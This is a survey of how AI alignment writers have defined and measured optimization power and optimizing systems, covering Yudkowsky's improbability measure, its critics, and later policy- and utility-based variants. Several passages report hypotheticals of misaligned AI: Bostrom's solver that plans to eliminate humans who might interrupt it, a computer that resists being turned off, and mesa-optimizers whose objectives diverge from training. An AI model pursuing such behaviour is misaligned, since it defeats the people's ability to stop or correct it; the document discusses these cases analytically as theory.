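# Definitions of optimization power and optimizing systems in AI alignment writing

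## What a definition of optimization is meant to do

In mathematics and computer science, optimization means finding the input that makes a stated quantity, the objective function, as large or as small as possible. Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, use the word more broadly, applying it to evolution, a team building a house, a tree growing toward its full height, and whatever happens inside a neural network that plans. Since 2008, several of these writers have tried to say precisely what these cases have in common and how to measure it. Some proposals produce a number, usually called optimization power, and others give a rule for deciding whether something is an optimizer. Much of the work appeared as essays on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum.

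### The ambiguity of "optimizer"

Skalse (2019), in *Two Senses of "Optimizer"*, distinguished two uses of the word. It can mean something that runs an optimization algorithm, such as a linear program solver, which finds the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints. It can also mean something whose actions reliably push the surrounding world in some direction, such as a human being. A system can be an optimizer in one sense but not the other. If someone connects a linear program solver to the controls of a simulated environment, its outputs will not push that environment in any particular direction unless the connection is ingenious. A simple reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and reward and keeps its estimates in a table, learns to steer its environment but runs no optimization algorithm internally.

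Arguments about AI danger can shift from one use to the other. Skalse's example is a passage in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about software that people use merely as a tool for finding solutions. Bostrom imagines that the software plans its own search and finds a plan that starts with acquiring more computing resources and eliminating humans who might interrupt. Skalse objects that the passage begins with a strong solver and ends with a system that acts on the world, without explaining the change.

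One commenter under the essay objected that every solver is a physical machine and therefore already acts on its surroundings. Skalse had anticipated this objection by comparing two computers. One solves large linear programs very quickly, and the other solves them while also trying to stop people from turning it off. The two plainly differ, and the harmless one might even be the better solver. Another commenter granted that a solver will not generally turn itself into an agent, but pointed out that a training procedure can turn it into one. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error, could produce a solver early in training and a system that steers the world later.

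That possibility leads to a third use of the word, for a trained model with its own objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) used the term mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself performs optimization. The learning algorithm that produced the model is also an optimizer, so a single training run can involve two optimizers, and their objectives may differ.

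### Why alignment writers want a definition

One purpose of a definition is to help people detect optimizers in the systems they build. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan (2018) worried that people might write code containing optimizers without realizing it. In his example, a programmer uses reinforcement learning to select a controller that earns high reward, and the controller turns out to choose its actions by optimizing some metric of its own. A careless definition would also count a bottle cap as an optimizer, because it reliably keeps water in a bottle, even though it is a rigid object that performs no such optimization. In a later review of the post, Filan wrote that its main contribution was to raise the question of which definition avoids such counterexamples, which it left open.

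A definition of optimization can also be meant to compare how powerful different optimizers are. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, held that the idea of a powerful optimization process is both necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If a machine's actions kill everyone, it doesn't matter whether anyone called it intelligent, and a machine that can barely steer the future can do little harm or good. On this view, danger comes in degrees, so it needs a scale. Yudkowsky rejected a suggestion to use memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth as the scale, because these are resources a system uses. He preferred to measure what the system achieves. To get at its intelligence, he would then divide that by the resources it used.

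Bostrom later wrote an equation with "intelligence" and "optimization power" as terms. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, list it among their examples of misused language. They call both terms suitcase words, Marvin Minsky's name for words that pack several meanings together, and object to the assumption that a single number could capture either. This is a fair objection to an equation whose terms nobody has defined precisely, and a good definition of optimization power would be the natural answer to it.

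The remaining reason to define optimization is to tell which trained models are themselves optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the safety properties of a learning algorithm may not carry over to an optimizer it produces, and they want to know under what circumstances it produces one. Training optimizes an image classifier for low error, for example, but the classifier does not in general optimize anything itself.

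### Three families of definition

One definition may not be able to serve all of these purposes, and the proposals differ. Three examples illustrate the differences: a thermostat that keeps a room at 20 °C, a chess program, and a rock on a beach.

Definitions in the improbable-outcome family, which began with Yudkowsky, measure how unlikely an equally good result would be if no optimizer were at work. Random legal moves almost never beat a strong chess player, so a program that wins such games gets a high score. The thermostat gets a lower one, since an unheated room is sometimes at 20 °C by chance. But the rock also gets a high score if one credits it with a preference for lying exactly where it lies. The economist Robin Hanson made the general point in a comment on *Optimization* that without some limit on which preferences are plausible, any behaviour counts as the optimization of something.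 Yudkowsky answered that one should ascribe preferences only where they help to predict what happens or shorten the description of it. Ascribing preferences to the rock does neither, since "the rock stays put" is already a minimal description.

Robust-convergence definitions do not use preferences. Flint (2020), in *The Ground of Optimization*, considers a whole physical system, including whatever is being optimized, and checks whether it keeps reaching the same small set of states despite disturbances. The room with its thermostat and heater qualifies because its temperature recovers after someone briefly opens a window. A chess program and its opponent qualify to the extent that the program still wins after someone shifts a few pieces mid-game. The rock does not qualify. Its molecules stay bound together, but Flint finds no tendency for it to move from a wide range of states into a narrow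 one. A satellite does not qualify either, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit.

Internal-search definitions classify a system by its algorithm rather than its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through candidate outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A chess program that generates moves and evaluates each one counts as an optimizer, even if it loses every game. The rock does not count because it has no algorithm. The thermostat does not count either, because it compares a reading with a setting and switches the heater on or off without searching through anything.

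The thermostat is therefore an optimizer of modest strength under the first two approaches, but not an optimizer under the internal-search approach. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, questioned this exclusion. He distinguished selection, where a process tries many options and keeps a good one, from control, where a process gets only one path through the world and must steer as it goes. Thermostats and plants are controllers without any obvious search, and Demski suspected the same of guided missiles. A plant still achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings, and a trained network of that sort might be badly misaligned without doing any search. The chess program does both, since it gets one attempt at each game and uses search to play it well.

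### The line of development, 2008 to 2023

Yudkowsky published *Optimization* on 13 September 2008 and described his measure at more length six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The measure did not win general agreement. In May 2012, the post *How to Measure Optimisation Power* raised the question of whether a fully defined, generally accepted measure existed. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky's seemed of little practical use and recommended a machine intelligence test by the AI researcher Shane Legg instead. Filan's bottle cap example, published in August 2018, moved attention from outcomes to mechanisms and helped motivate the internal-search definition that Hubinger and colleagues published in June 2019. Demski replied the same month, and Skalse's essay appeared in August. Flint's essay followed in June 2020 and set out to resolve cases that included Filan's counterexamples.

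In May 2023, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023) returned to the numerical approach, taking Claude Shannon's theory of communication as its model. Shannon had turned "information" from a vague word into a quantity that engineers could express in bits across very different settings. The post raises the possibility of doing the same for optimization, which still had no standard measure fifteen years after the first formula, and reviews several candidates.

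### Preferences, baselines and bits

The quantitative proposals draw on a handful of concepts, and the thermostat can illustrate all of them. The figures below are invented.

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. For the room, it might put 20 °C above 18 °C and 18 °C above 10 °C. A utility function also measures the size of these differences by assigning each outcome a number, say 10, 8 and 0. The sizes matter when outcomes are uncertain. With these utilities, a coin flip between 20 °C and 10 °C is worth 5 on average, so a certain 18 °C, worth 8, is preferable. With utilities of 10, 3 and 0, the ranking of temperatures is the same, but the flip is preferable because the certain 18 °C is worth only 3. The scale and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, so multiplying 10, 8 and 0 by three and adding five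 gives utilities of 35, 29 and 5, which lead to exactly the same choices. Yudkowsky's measure of outcomes needs only the ordering, though he notes that judging plans with uncertain results takes a utility function.

A baseline distribution gives the probabilities of the outcomes when no optimizer acts. Suppose that without heating the room is at 10 °C on five days in eight, at 18 °C on two and at 20 °C on one. Optimization power is minus the logarithm of the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the outcome reached:

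optimization power = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good)

With base 2 the unit is the bit, and each extra bit halves the size of the target. A thermostat that brings the room to 20 °C hits a one-in-eight target and scores 3 bits. One that manages only 18 °C scores about 1.4 bits, because the baseline does at least that well on three days in eight. Twenty bits means a target of about one in a million. Some authors use natural logarithms, which give nats, and 3 bits are about 2.1 nats.

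The score depends on the baseline as much as on the thermostat. If the baseline is a heater that someone turns on at random, so that the room reaches 20 °C on half of all days, the same performance earns 1 bit. Demski explains why a baseline is harder to choose for a controller than for a selection process. A selection process works from an explicit list of options, so a random draw from that list is an obvious baseline. A controller takes a single path, so someone has to judge what would otherwise have happened.

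Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions instead of scoring one outcome. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum, over all outcomes x, of P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). Suppose an unreliable thermostat gets the room to 20 °C on half of all days, against one in eight in the original baseline. The divergence of the thermostat's distribution from the baseline is ½ log₂ 4 + ½ log₂ (4/7), or about 0.60 bits. Reversing the order gives about 0.46 bits, so the order has to be stated. KL divergence also does not depend on preferences. A fault that keeps the room from ever reaching 20 °C makes the outcome worse, but the resulting distribution still has a divergence of about 0.19 bits from the baseline.

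### Mathiness and three tests of use

Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, used the term "mathiness" for a style that mixes words and symbols as mathematical theory does but leaves room for slippage between them. Lipton and Steinhardt describe the same habit in machine learning, where apparent technical depth can make a weak argument seem stronger. A formula for optimization power would be mathiness if it made claims about dangerous AI seem more authoritative but nobody ever used it to work anything out.

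Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors check themselves by asking whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system to work. Applied to definitions of optimization, that comes to three questions:

1. Has anyone computed a number from data on a real system? The thermostat figures above do not count. A log of actual room temperatures, with the heating on and off, would.
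2. Has anyone used the definition to reach a verdict on a trained model? Bottle caps and rocks are useful for finding faults in a definition, but the systems that worry alignment writers are neural networks, and their workings are much harder to read.
3. Did the number or verdict predict something that somebody then checked? Yudkowsky observes that an opponent of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could predict that it would win far more easily than which moves it would make. That is the right kind of prediction, but no calculation of bits went into it.

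In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky concedes that nobody will be able to calculate exact optimization power for the vast majority of real problems. He defends the notion as an ideal, like exact Bayesian updating over all hypotheses, which nobody can carry out either. The comparison is reasonable, but statisticians routinely compute approximations to Bayesian updating and check the results against data, so the defence works only if somebody can approximate optimization power too.

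## Optimization power as the improbability of an outcome

*Measuring Optimization Power* describes optimization power as the negative base-2 logarithm of the total baseline probability of the outcome reached and every other outcome ranked at least as high.

mattmacdermott gives the example of a system that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely under the baseline, the total is 2/8, and minus the logarithm of one quarter is 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit, and the worst nothing, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. When the outcomes form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum.

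The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky remarks that someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm also makes scores additive. If a system hits a one-in-four target (2 bits) in one process and a one-in-eight target (3 bits) in an unrelated process, it has hit a joint target of one in 32 (5 bits).

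An outcome can score high without being the best possible. *Optimization* uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which is not optimal because faster and safer cars are possible. But of all the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms, only a tiny fraction make a vehicle of any kind, so its designers still achieved a very improbable outcome.

### Luck and uncertain results

Because the score belongs to an outcome, luck counts as much as skill. A lottery winner who had one chance in ten million scores about 23 bits. To score a choice instead, mattmacdermott defines the power of an action as the expected power of its outcomes:

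power of an action = Σ P(outcome | action) × power of that outcome

An action that leads with equal probability to the best or the worst of the eight outcomes has a power of ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 bits, slightly more than the 1.4 bits of an action that is certain to produce the third best. The first action has more power however terrible the worst outcome is, because a preference ordering only ranks outcomes and doesn't measure how good or bad they are.

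Stuart Armstrong had raised this problem on LessWrong in 2012. He gave eight equally likely outcomes the utilities 0 to 7 and considered a 50/50 gamble between the best, which scores 3 bits, and the fourth best, which scores 1. The gamble averages 2 bits, the same score as getting the second best outcome for sure. If the best outcome is worth ten trillion instead of 7, the ranking and the scores don't change, but the gamble becomes far better than a guaranteed second best. If the second best outcome is then raised to ten trillion minus one, the gamble becomes far worse than a guaranteed second best, and the scores still don't change.

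Armstrong was also testing Yudkowsky's analogy with entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. In Yudkowsky's example, a single switch determines whether the world is saved, and nobody knows how it is set. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of entropy from something people care about. The second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat, which nobody cares about. Yudkowsky therefore describes the improbability of an equally good outcome as the system's "negentropy" relative to a preference ordering.

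The additive property fits this analogy, as Armstrong acknowledged, but gambles do not. To calculate an entropy, one would average the two scores in his example and add one bit for the uncertainty about which outcome will occur. That gives 3 bits, the same score as getting the best outcome for certain, although a gamble between the best outcome and something worse can't be as good.

Armstrong also tried counting every probabilistic mixture of the eight outcomes as an outcome. With a uniform baseline over all the mixtures, getting the best outcome with certainty has probability zero, so its score is infinite. One commenter was not worried by this, since nobody achieves absolute certainty. Another suggested ranking the system's possible outputs instead of the final states of the world, since an output is always definite even when its consequences are uncertain.

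Yudkowsky had sketched something similar. An observer who knows a utility function as well as a ranking can measure how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. This method ranks plans instead of outcomes, averaging over each plan's possible outcomes before ranking. It seems the better way to handle uncertainty, although it requires more information than the original measure.

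### Surprise as evidence

Yudkowsky meant the measure to fit into Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer revises the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence arrives. The score measures how surprising an outcome this good would be if there were no optimizer. He concludes that highly optimized events are strong evidence that an optimizer is present.

The observer needs a way to tell what the optimizer wants. Suppose 30 coin flips produce a random-looking sequence. If a mind wanted exactly that sequence, it has exerted 30 bits of optimization power. But specifying the sequence it wanted also takes 30 bits, so the hypothesis doesn't shorten the description of what happened. Yudkowsky therefore says in his answer to Hanson that ascribing preferences should shorten the description of events. This rule is a form of Occam's razor known as minimum message length.

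An observer needs some evidence to establish that there is an optimizer at all, some to infer its preferences and some to estimate its power. These inferences must then predict the remaining evidence well enough to make up for the evidence already used. As with the rock on the beach, there must also be no better description that doesn't mention goals. Yudkowsky accepts that this depends on the observer, because a sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine and would have no need to mention what the human wanted.

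A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the link to Bayesian evidence repeats the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is the probability, if nothing interesting is happening, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Bayesian evidence is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the actual result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would exert at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against there being an optimizer, even though its p-value, the baseline probability of doing at least that well, is only 1 in 1,024.

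The commenter allowed that the measure would work if an optimizer were equally likely to exert any number of bits. Suppose that an optimizer is equally likely to exert any amount between 0 and 100 bits, and that outcomes vary continuously. A 10-bit outcome then favours the optimizer hypothesis by about 15 to 1, far less than the 1,000 to 1 that a reader might infer from "10 bits". Each further bit doubles the ratio, so under that assumption the score tracks the evidence but overstates it by a constant factor. Under other assumptions, the score may not track the evidence at all. The objection seems correct. An observer who already has beliefs about how strong optimizers tend to be can compute the likelihood ratio directly, and the score can't replace that ratio for an observer who has no such beliefs.

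### Power, intelligence and cost

A commenter on *Optimization* found it odd that, under such a definition, amputating a man's limbs would immediately make him less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that it would make him less powerful, and that a man who could still get what he wanted from the world without limbs would have to be very intelligent. Yudkowsky would calculate intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used, which include limbs. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he adds that intelligence must work across domains.

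Power in this sense includes anything that helps a system achieve its goals, so it depends on the system's position as well as its abilities. Armstrong observed that an idiot king has more of it than a brilliant peasant, and that a naive search program spread across the internet has more than a much better program on an antique computer. Connecting a program to the internet can greatly change its score. Armstrong did not consider this dependence on position a defect, because the aim was to measure how powerful a system actually is.

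Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on these posts, complained that the formula includes neither the number of attempts nor the time they take. Without these, he argued, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and so always finds the optimum. The reply in the 2012 discussion *How to measure optimisation power* was that the measure already accounts for resource use implicitly, because a machine that spends all its time calculating achieves nothing in the world. For example, if someone will smash the machine in a year unless it produces a result, and exhaustive search takes longer than that, its score is zero.

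This reply works for systems that act under real deadlines. It helps less when an engineer is comparing two search algorithms that both find the best answer, one in a second and the other in a week. Both algorithms get the same score, so the engineer would need Yudkowsky's separate notion of efficiency to tell them apart.

The score is also hard to compute. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate exact values for most real problems. An exact value requires knowing the total probability of all the better outcomes, including those that nobody has found. Sampling from the baseline helps only for modest scores. One would expect to need about a million samples to see even one outcome as good as a 20-bit result, and about 10^30 samples for a 100-bit result.

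### Easy targets in large spaces

The most sustained criticism of the measure came from Shane Legg. Legg and Hutter (2007) had taken the essential features of experts' informal definitions of human intelligence and turned them into a mathematical measure of intelligence for arbitrary machines. In a comment on *Optimization*, Legg argued that the size of a target relative to the space around it is not enough to characterize an optimizer's power. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space is smooth and slopes toward it everywhere, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or its slopes lead away from the target.

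Another commenter suggested transforming hard spaces into easy ones before comparing targets. Legg replied that one can always do this by listing all the points in order of desirability, which reduces the search to picking the first item, but making that list already requires solving the problem.

Phil Goetz, another participant, gave the simple example of a program that searches for the point x with the smallest length. The answer is the origin, and any program that moves steadily toward smaller lengths will approach it. If x has 100 coordinates, doubling the range of each one multiplies the volume of the space by 2¹⁰⁰. A program that ends up equally close to the origin then scores 100 extra bits while doing hardly any extra work.

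Armstrong gave an even simpler case, which he credited to Tyler. An agent has to print a whole number and prefers smaller ones, so it prints zero. If the printer can produce any number of up to ten digits, all equally likely under the baseline, the agent scores about 33 bits. A twenty-digit printer doubles its score to about 66.

Yudkowsky replied to Legg that difficulty differs from power. How hard a problem feels depends on who is solving it. Someone looking for lost keys starts in the most likely places, and an answer found early in a search seems obvious. A superhuman programmer might find writing Deep Blue as easy as computing a familiar number sequence, but the program would play chess just as well however easy it was to write. He argued that Deep Blue should be compared with Garry Kasparov, the champion it played, because both exert power in every game, whereas the programmers made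 their effort once.

Legg was not satisfied. He wrote that he knew most of this from his own work, and that Yudkowsky had offered the number of bits as a way "to quantify the power of a mind". By that measure, a very simple algorithm on very modest hardware can score extremely high on a problem like Goetz's, but nobody would call it a powerful mind. He thought one could deny this only by relying heavily on the no-free-lunch theorems, under which no search method outperforms any other on average over all possible problems.

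A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Toby made a similar point with two tasks that each require a string of ten million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same, so only two strings qualify. If every string is equally likely, success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. In the second, the string must be an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits. Yet the second task takes much more time and memory than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

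Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because the reader immediately sees a short program for it. A solver that tried random strings and learned from a black box only whether each one passed would find the identical bits harder. He considered impressiveness a more complicated notion that should be built from optimization power and facts about how humans search.

He also conceded that it is more natural to speak of optimization across several problems than on one, because for a single problem "this is the goal" may be no shorter a message than "this is the output". By this message-length test, nobody should describe the program that prints ten million zeros as an optimizer, whatever its score.

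These replies defend the measure as a definition, since the size of a target and the difficulty of the search are different quantities, but they give less support for using it as a scale of danger. A program can score a hundred bits, or ten million, on an unimportant problem, so a high score isn't a reason for concern unless we know which outcomes it refers to. Yudkowsky partly agreed, writing to Legg that optimization may not be very interesting until it has to work across several domains or unfamiliar ones.

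The measure can also give a powerful optimizer a low score. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell that captures the energy of a star, to power endless checks that the coin is really gone. It scores slightly less than 1 bit, because the coin would have failed to land heads about half the time anyway. An optimizer can never score more than 1 bit on a goal that the baseline satisfies half the time, however much it does to ensure success.

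Under Yudkowsky's framework, an observer can score a device by how useful it is for some further goal, and so could give the Dyson sphere an enormous score as an energy collector. But the observer then has to decide which intermediate achievements to score, and the AI's goal no longer determines the ranking, even though it was supposed to.

Armstrong reached a similar conclusion by comparing two AIs that are identical except for their goals. The first AI's goal is to compose a brilliant sonnet, and the second's is to compose one while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. The first has more power because it can achieve its goal, but the second is plausibly more dangerous. Armstrong considered measuring power assuming humans try to stop the system, so that its score would reflect how well it overcomes resistance. Even then, a highly capable system with a nearly unachievable goal would score low.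 He suggested that the difference between a system's scores with and without human opposition might be more informative, but did not develop the idea.

### Choosing the baseline

All of these examples need a baseline for what would happen without the optimizer, and Yudkowsky's two essays describe it slightly differently. *Optimization* proposes a measure on the space of possible states, which for a discrete space can be a simple count. *Measuring Optimization Power* still allows counting, but also describes the baseline as a prior measure of "the unoptimized probabilities".

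As with the thermostat, the choice can change the result a great deal. In the discussion under mattmacdermott's post, one participant imagined a robot that tidies a room, which can be either tidy or untidy. The robot's builder believes that without the robot the room would be untidy with probability 2047/2048, so a tidy room scores 11 bits. If one instead counts the two states as equally likely, it scores 1 bit.

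Counting also depends on how finely one divides the world into states. If the states are arrangements of atoms, most of them are scattered gas. A large share of the Corolla's bits then presumably comes from its being solid, which is also true of a heap of scrap metal. Comparing the Corolla with random assemblies of car parts instead would exclude those bits and leave the ones that reflect good design.

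Yudkowsky noticed that people often use a demanding baseline without realizing it. If a human finds a solution with no apparent effort, people treat a solution that good as probable and give it little credit, even if a chimpanzee could never have found it. He thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress. They were comparing machines with what a person finds obvious, and the machines of 2008 looked worse than useless by that standard.

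Armstrong's deepest objection concerns the meaning of "without the optimizer". Suppose a system S brings about the second best of eight outcomes, which are assumed to be equally likely if S does not exist. These outcomes are final states of the world, so a full description of each includes whether S is in it. If S is present, seven of the eight are impossible, because S would never allow them. Comparing the two cases therefore requires matching each world that contains S with a world that is the same "apart from S". Armstrong doubted that this made sense for a system with huge effects on its surroundings. He concluded that the measure needs some kind of coarse-graining, a rule for which details to ignore when deciding whether two worlds count as the same outcome.

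Abram Demski argues that constructing the baseline already requires knowing where the agent is. He uses Yudkowsky's example of a passenger whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. If we sample routes from his beliefs, the turns look random, yet every route reaches the airport on time because he believes that his friend is competent and wants to get there. These beliefs differ from the natural baseline, in which the friend turns at random at every junction.

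To get the baseline, one must remove the friend's competence from the passenger's beliefs but keep the beliefs about the streets, the car and the traffic. People can often do this by common sense. Demski suspects that an algorithm would need an "agency detector" to do it, since it would have to draw a boundary around the agent before removing beliefs about it. On his view, the measure can check something one has already identified as an agent, but it can't find agents.

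Demski's own proposal uses the observer's actual beliefs and does not require imagining the world without the agent. An observer regards a system as optimizing an objective if, after learning the system's choice, the observer would make the same choice to pursue that objective. For example, the passenger would make the same turns as his friend if he wanted to reach the airport. This definition gives a yes or no instead of a number of bits, although Demski suggests a partial ranking. If Alice would still follow Carol's choice after learning Bob's, but would not follow Bob's after learning Carol's, she regards Carol as the better optimizer.

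Relying on beliefs at all raises a further worry. A commenter on mattmacdermott's post objected that, under this definition, learning more about an agent's inner workings should make its results less surprising and therefore less optimized. Someone who wrote an optimization algorithm and knew where it would end up could no longer call it an optimization algorithm.

The reply was that the measure is necessarily relative to a prior, and that this prior assumes no optimizer, whether or not the observer believes that. Knowing that an optimizer is present makes its result unsurprising, but does not change how surprising the same result would be without one. The robot's builder can know exactly how it works and still give it a score of 11 bits, because the builder expects the room to be untidy without it. The score rises as the builder becomes more certain that the room would be untidy.

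This answers the complaint about knowledge, but Demski's objection remains, because the observer still has to work out what would happen without the optimizer. One practical suggestion from the same discussion is to run a controlled experiment. An experimenter would set up the messy room with the robot and record the result, then do the same without the robot. Repeating the trial in many rooms without a robot would show how often a room becomes tidy without one, so the experimenter could measure the baseline instead of imagining it.

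This seems to be enough for a removable device. The experimenter lifts the agent out of the room and so draws the boundary around it, which is the step Demski could not see how to automate. This approach helps much less with evolution, a national economy or an AI system on which thousands of businesses depend, since nobody can remove those and leave everything else as it was. Even for the robot, an empty space is only one possible baseline. A broken robot that bumps into the furniture would give a different one, and so would a person with a broom.

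Some participants doubted that a baseline of this kind could measure anything real. One compared getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert. A good baseline would reflect that the second is harder, but constructing it requires already knowing what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the measure was meant to explain. Another participant hoped to replace beliefs with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of a state. On this approach, a system undergoes optimization when that length falls, but the proponent was still working out the mathematics. A third thought that anyone who tried to do without a baseline would in effect still choose one and merely call it objective.

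### Comparing policies instead of outcomes

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has developed a variant that changes what the baseline is about. It ranks policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what an agent does after any sequence of observations. Given a utility function U, a set of beliefs about the environment and a baseline distribution over policies, the score is

g(policy | U) = −log₂ P(a randomly drawn policy has at least as much expected utility)

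Suppose the drive to the airport has ten junctions and the friend can turn left or right at each, which gives 1,024 possible sequences of turns. If only four of them, including the friend's own, get the passenger there at least as quickly on average, the friend scores 8 bits with a uniform baseline.

Scoring policies this way resolves several of the earlier difficulties. It can handle uncertain results because each policy has a single expected utility before the ranking begins. It doesn't require imagining a world without the agent, because it compares the agent's behaviour with other behaviour by something in the same position. An idiot king no longer outscores a brilliant peasant merely by having an army, since the random policies he is compared with would have the army too. The army is still relevant to how dangerous the king is, so the policy score measures something different from Yudkowsky's.

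The baseline over policies need not be uniform. In one version, Kosoy favors simpler policies by giving a policy of complexity C a weight of 2^−C, where complexity includes the length of the program that specifies the policy and the time and memory it needs. Kosoy notes that if the utility function and the beliefs are fixed, the result is essentially Yudkowsky's measure with the policy as the outcome. A simplicity weighting also lowers the score for the ten million identical bits. A very short program prints them, so random programs would produce them fairly often, and the score falls from millions of bits to roughly the length of that program.

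When the utility function is unknown, Kosoy subtracts its complexity from the score, along with a penalty for unusual beliefs about the environment. Roughly, a policy scores high if no much simpler policy would do as well and the goal it serves is simple to state. This addresses Hanson's point that any behaviour optimizes something. One can always invent the goal of doing exactly what the agent did, but describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so the deduction cancels the score. The reasoning resembles Yudkowsky's message-length test, but Kosoy builds it into the formula.

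It also lets an observer infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. In a simplified version of Kosoy's 2022 approach, each candidate utility function receives a weight of 2^g × 2^−K, where K is the length of its shortest description. A simple goal that the agent pursues moderately well can then outweigh a complicated one that it pursues perfectly, and human mistakes can be interpreted as weak optimization rather than strange desires.

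The difficulty Demski identified returns in another form, because replacing a policy with a random alternative requires knowing which part of the world is carrying it out. This is easy in a program with clearly marked inputs and outputs. The 2022 group implemented a small example of that kind, with an agent cleanly separated from its environment and only a few possible goals, policies and environments. They eventually wanted to apply the method to people as represented in a neural network's world model, but did not know, even in principle, how to identify all the programs running there.

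## Measures built from utility functions, and an impossibility result

Armstrong's gambles showed that a score based on a ranking ignores how much better one outcome is than another, and the same problem arises without gambles. In mattmacdermott's example, a system achieves the second best of three outcomes. This seems more of an achievement if that outcome is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, but the score is the same in both cases.

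*Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (Altair, 2012) finds the same problem in the outcomes that a system does not reach. Suppose two systems achieve equally good results, and each had a baseline chance of 10% of doing at least that well. Both score 3.3 bits, even if the first system missed only slightly better outcomes and the second missed vastly better ones. The scores are also equal if the worse outcomes would have been catastrophic only for the second system.

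Using utilities would fix this but introduce a new constraint. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Their theorem leaves the function's scale and zero point open, so the thermostat's two sets of utilities (10, 8 and 0, or 35, 29 and 5) represent the same preferences. The two sets agree only on ratios of differences. In both, for example, the utility of 18 °C is 80% of the way from the lowest utility to the highest.

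A measure that gives different results for the two versions partly reflects an arbitrary choice of units. The plain gain in expected utility is one such measure. With the original baseline, a thermostat that always reaches 20 °C gains 6.75 on the first scale and 20.25 on the second.

### Growth in expected utility

Altair proposed measuring an optimizer's power at each instant by tracking the expected utility of the future as it acts. He wanted the score to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant positive power to produce exponential growth, because optimizers tend to improve themselves and so get increasing returns.

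The rate of change alone doesn't meet the second condition, since a constant rate produces growth in a straight line. Dividing the rate by expected utility does produce exponential growth, but if expected utility is negative and falling, the two minus signs cancel and the score is positive. Altair therefore tentatively divided by the absolute value:

optimization power = rate of change of expected utility / |expected utility|

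Moving the zero point of the utilities changes this ratio, though changing their scale doesn't. If expected utility is 10 and rises by 1 per hour, the ratio is 0.1 per hour. Adding 90 to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged but reduces the ratio to 0.01 per hour. If expected utility is zero, the ratio is undefined.

Altair thought the absolute value looked ad hoc, but he tried to justify a fixed zero point. He suggested that having no resources has zero utility, because an optimizer without resources can't do anything. A commenter replied that he was confusing the value of the present world with the resources for improving a future one. The reply seems right, because a program whose only goal is to switch itself off would be in its best possible state with no resources.

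The same commenter preferred the plain rate of change to a requirement of exponential growth, which one would expect from a system whose power is itself growing. Another proposed taking the difference between the system's expected utility and the average utility over all the outputs it could have produced, then dividing by the standard deviation of utility across those outputs. Rescaling or shifting the utility function doesn't change this measure. Altair objected to its baseline because forest fires and natural selection have no clear list of possible outputs, and random outputs from a powerful AI could be so destructive that they poorly represent what would happen by default.

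### Utility as code length

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) connects utility to information theory in a different way. An efficient code gives short descriptions to likely outcomes, just as Morse code uses one symbol for "e" and four for "q". The ideal length for an outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so an outcome with probability 1/8 gets a 3-bit description.

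Wentworth defines optimizing a system as reducing the number of bits needed to describe it in a fixed code. For example, if the code gives short descriptions to worlds with a finished house and long ones to worlds with piles of lumber, then building the house shortens the description of the world.

Any utility function over finitely many outcomes can supply such a code. One way is to give each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, so that each extra point of utility shortens its description by one bit. For example, if three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, their probabilities are 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25, and their descriptions take about 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits.

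A guaranteed utility of 3 therefore takes 1.64 bits to describe, and an even chance of 0 or 4 takes 2.64 bits on average. The one-bit difference equals the difference between their expected utilities, 3 and 2. Minimizing expected description length is the same as maximizing expected utility.

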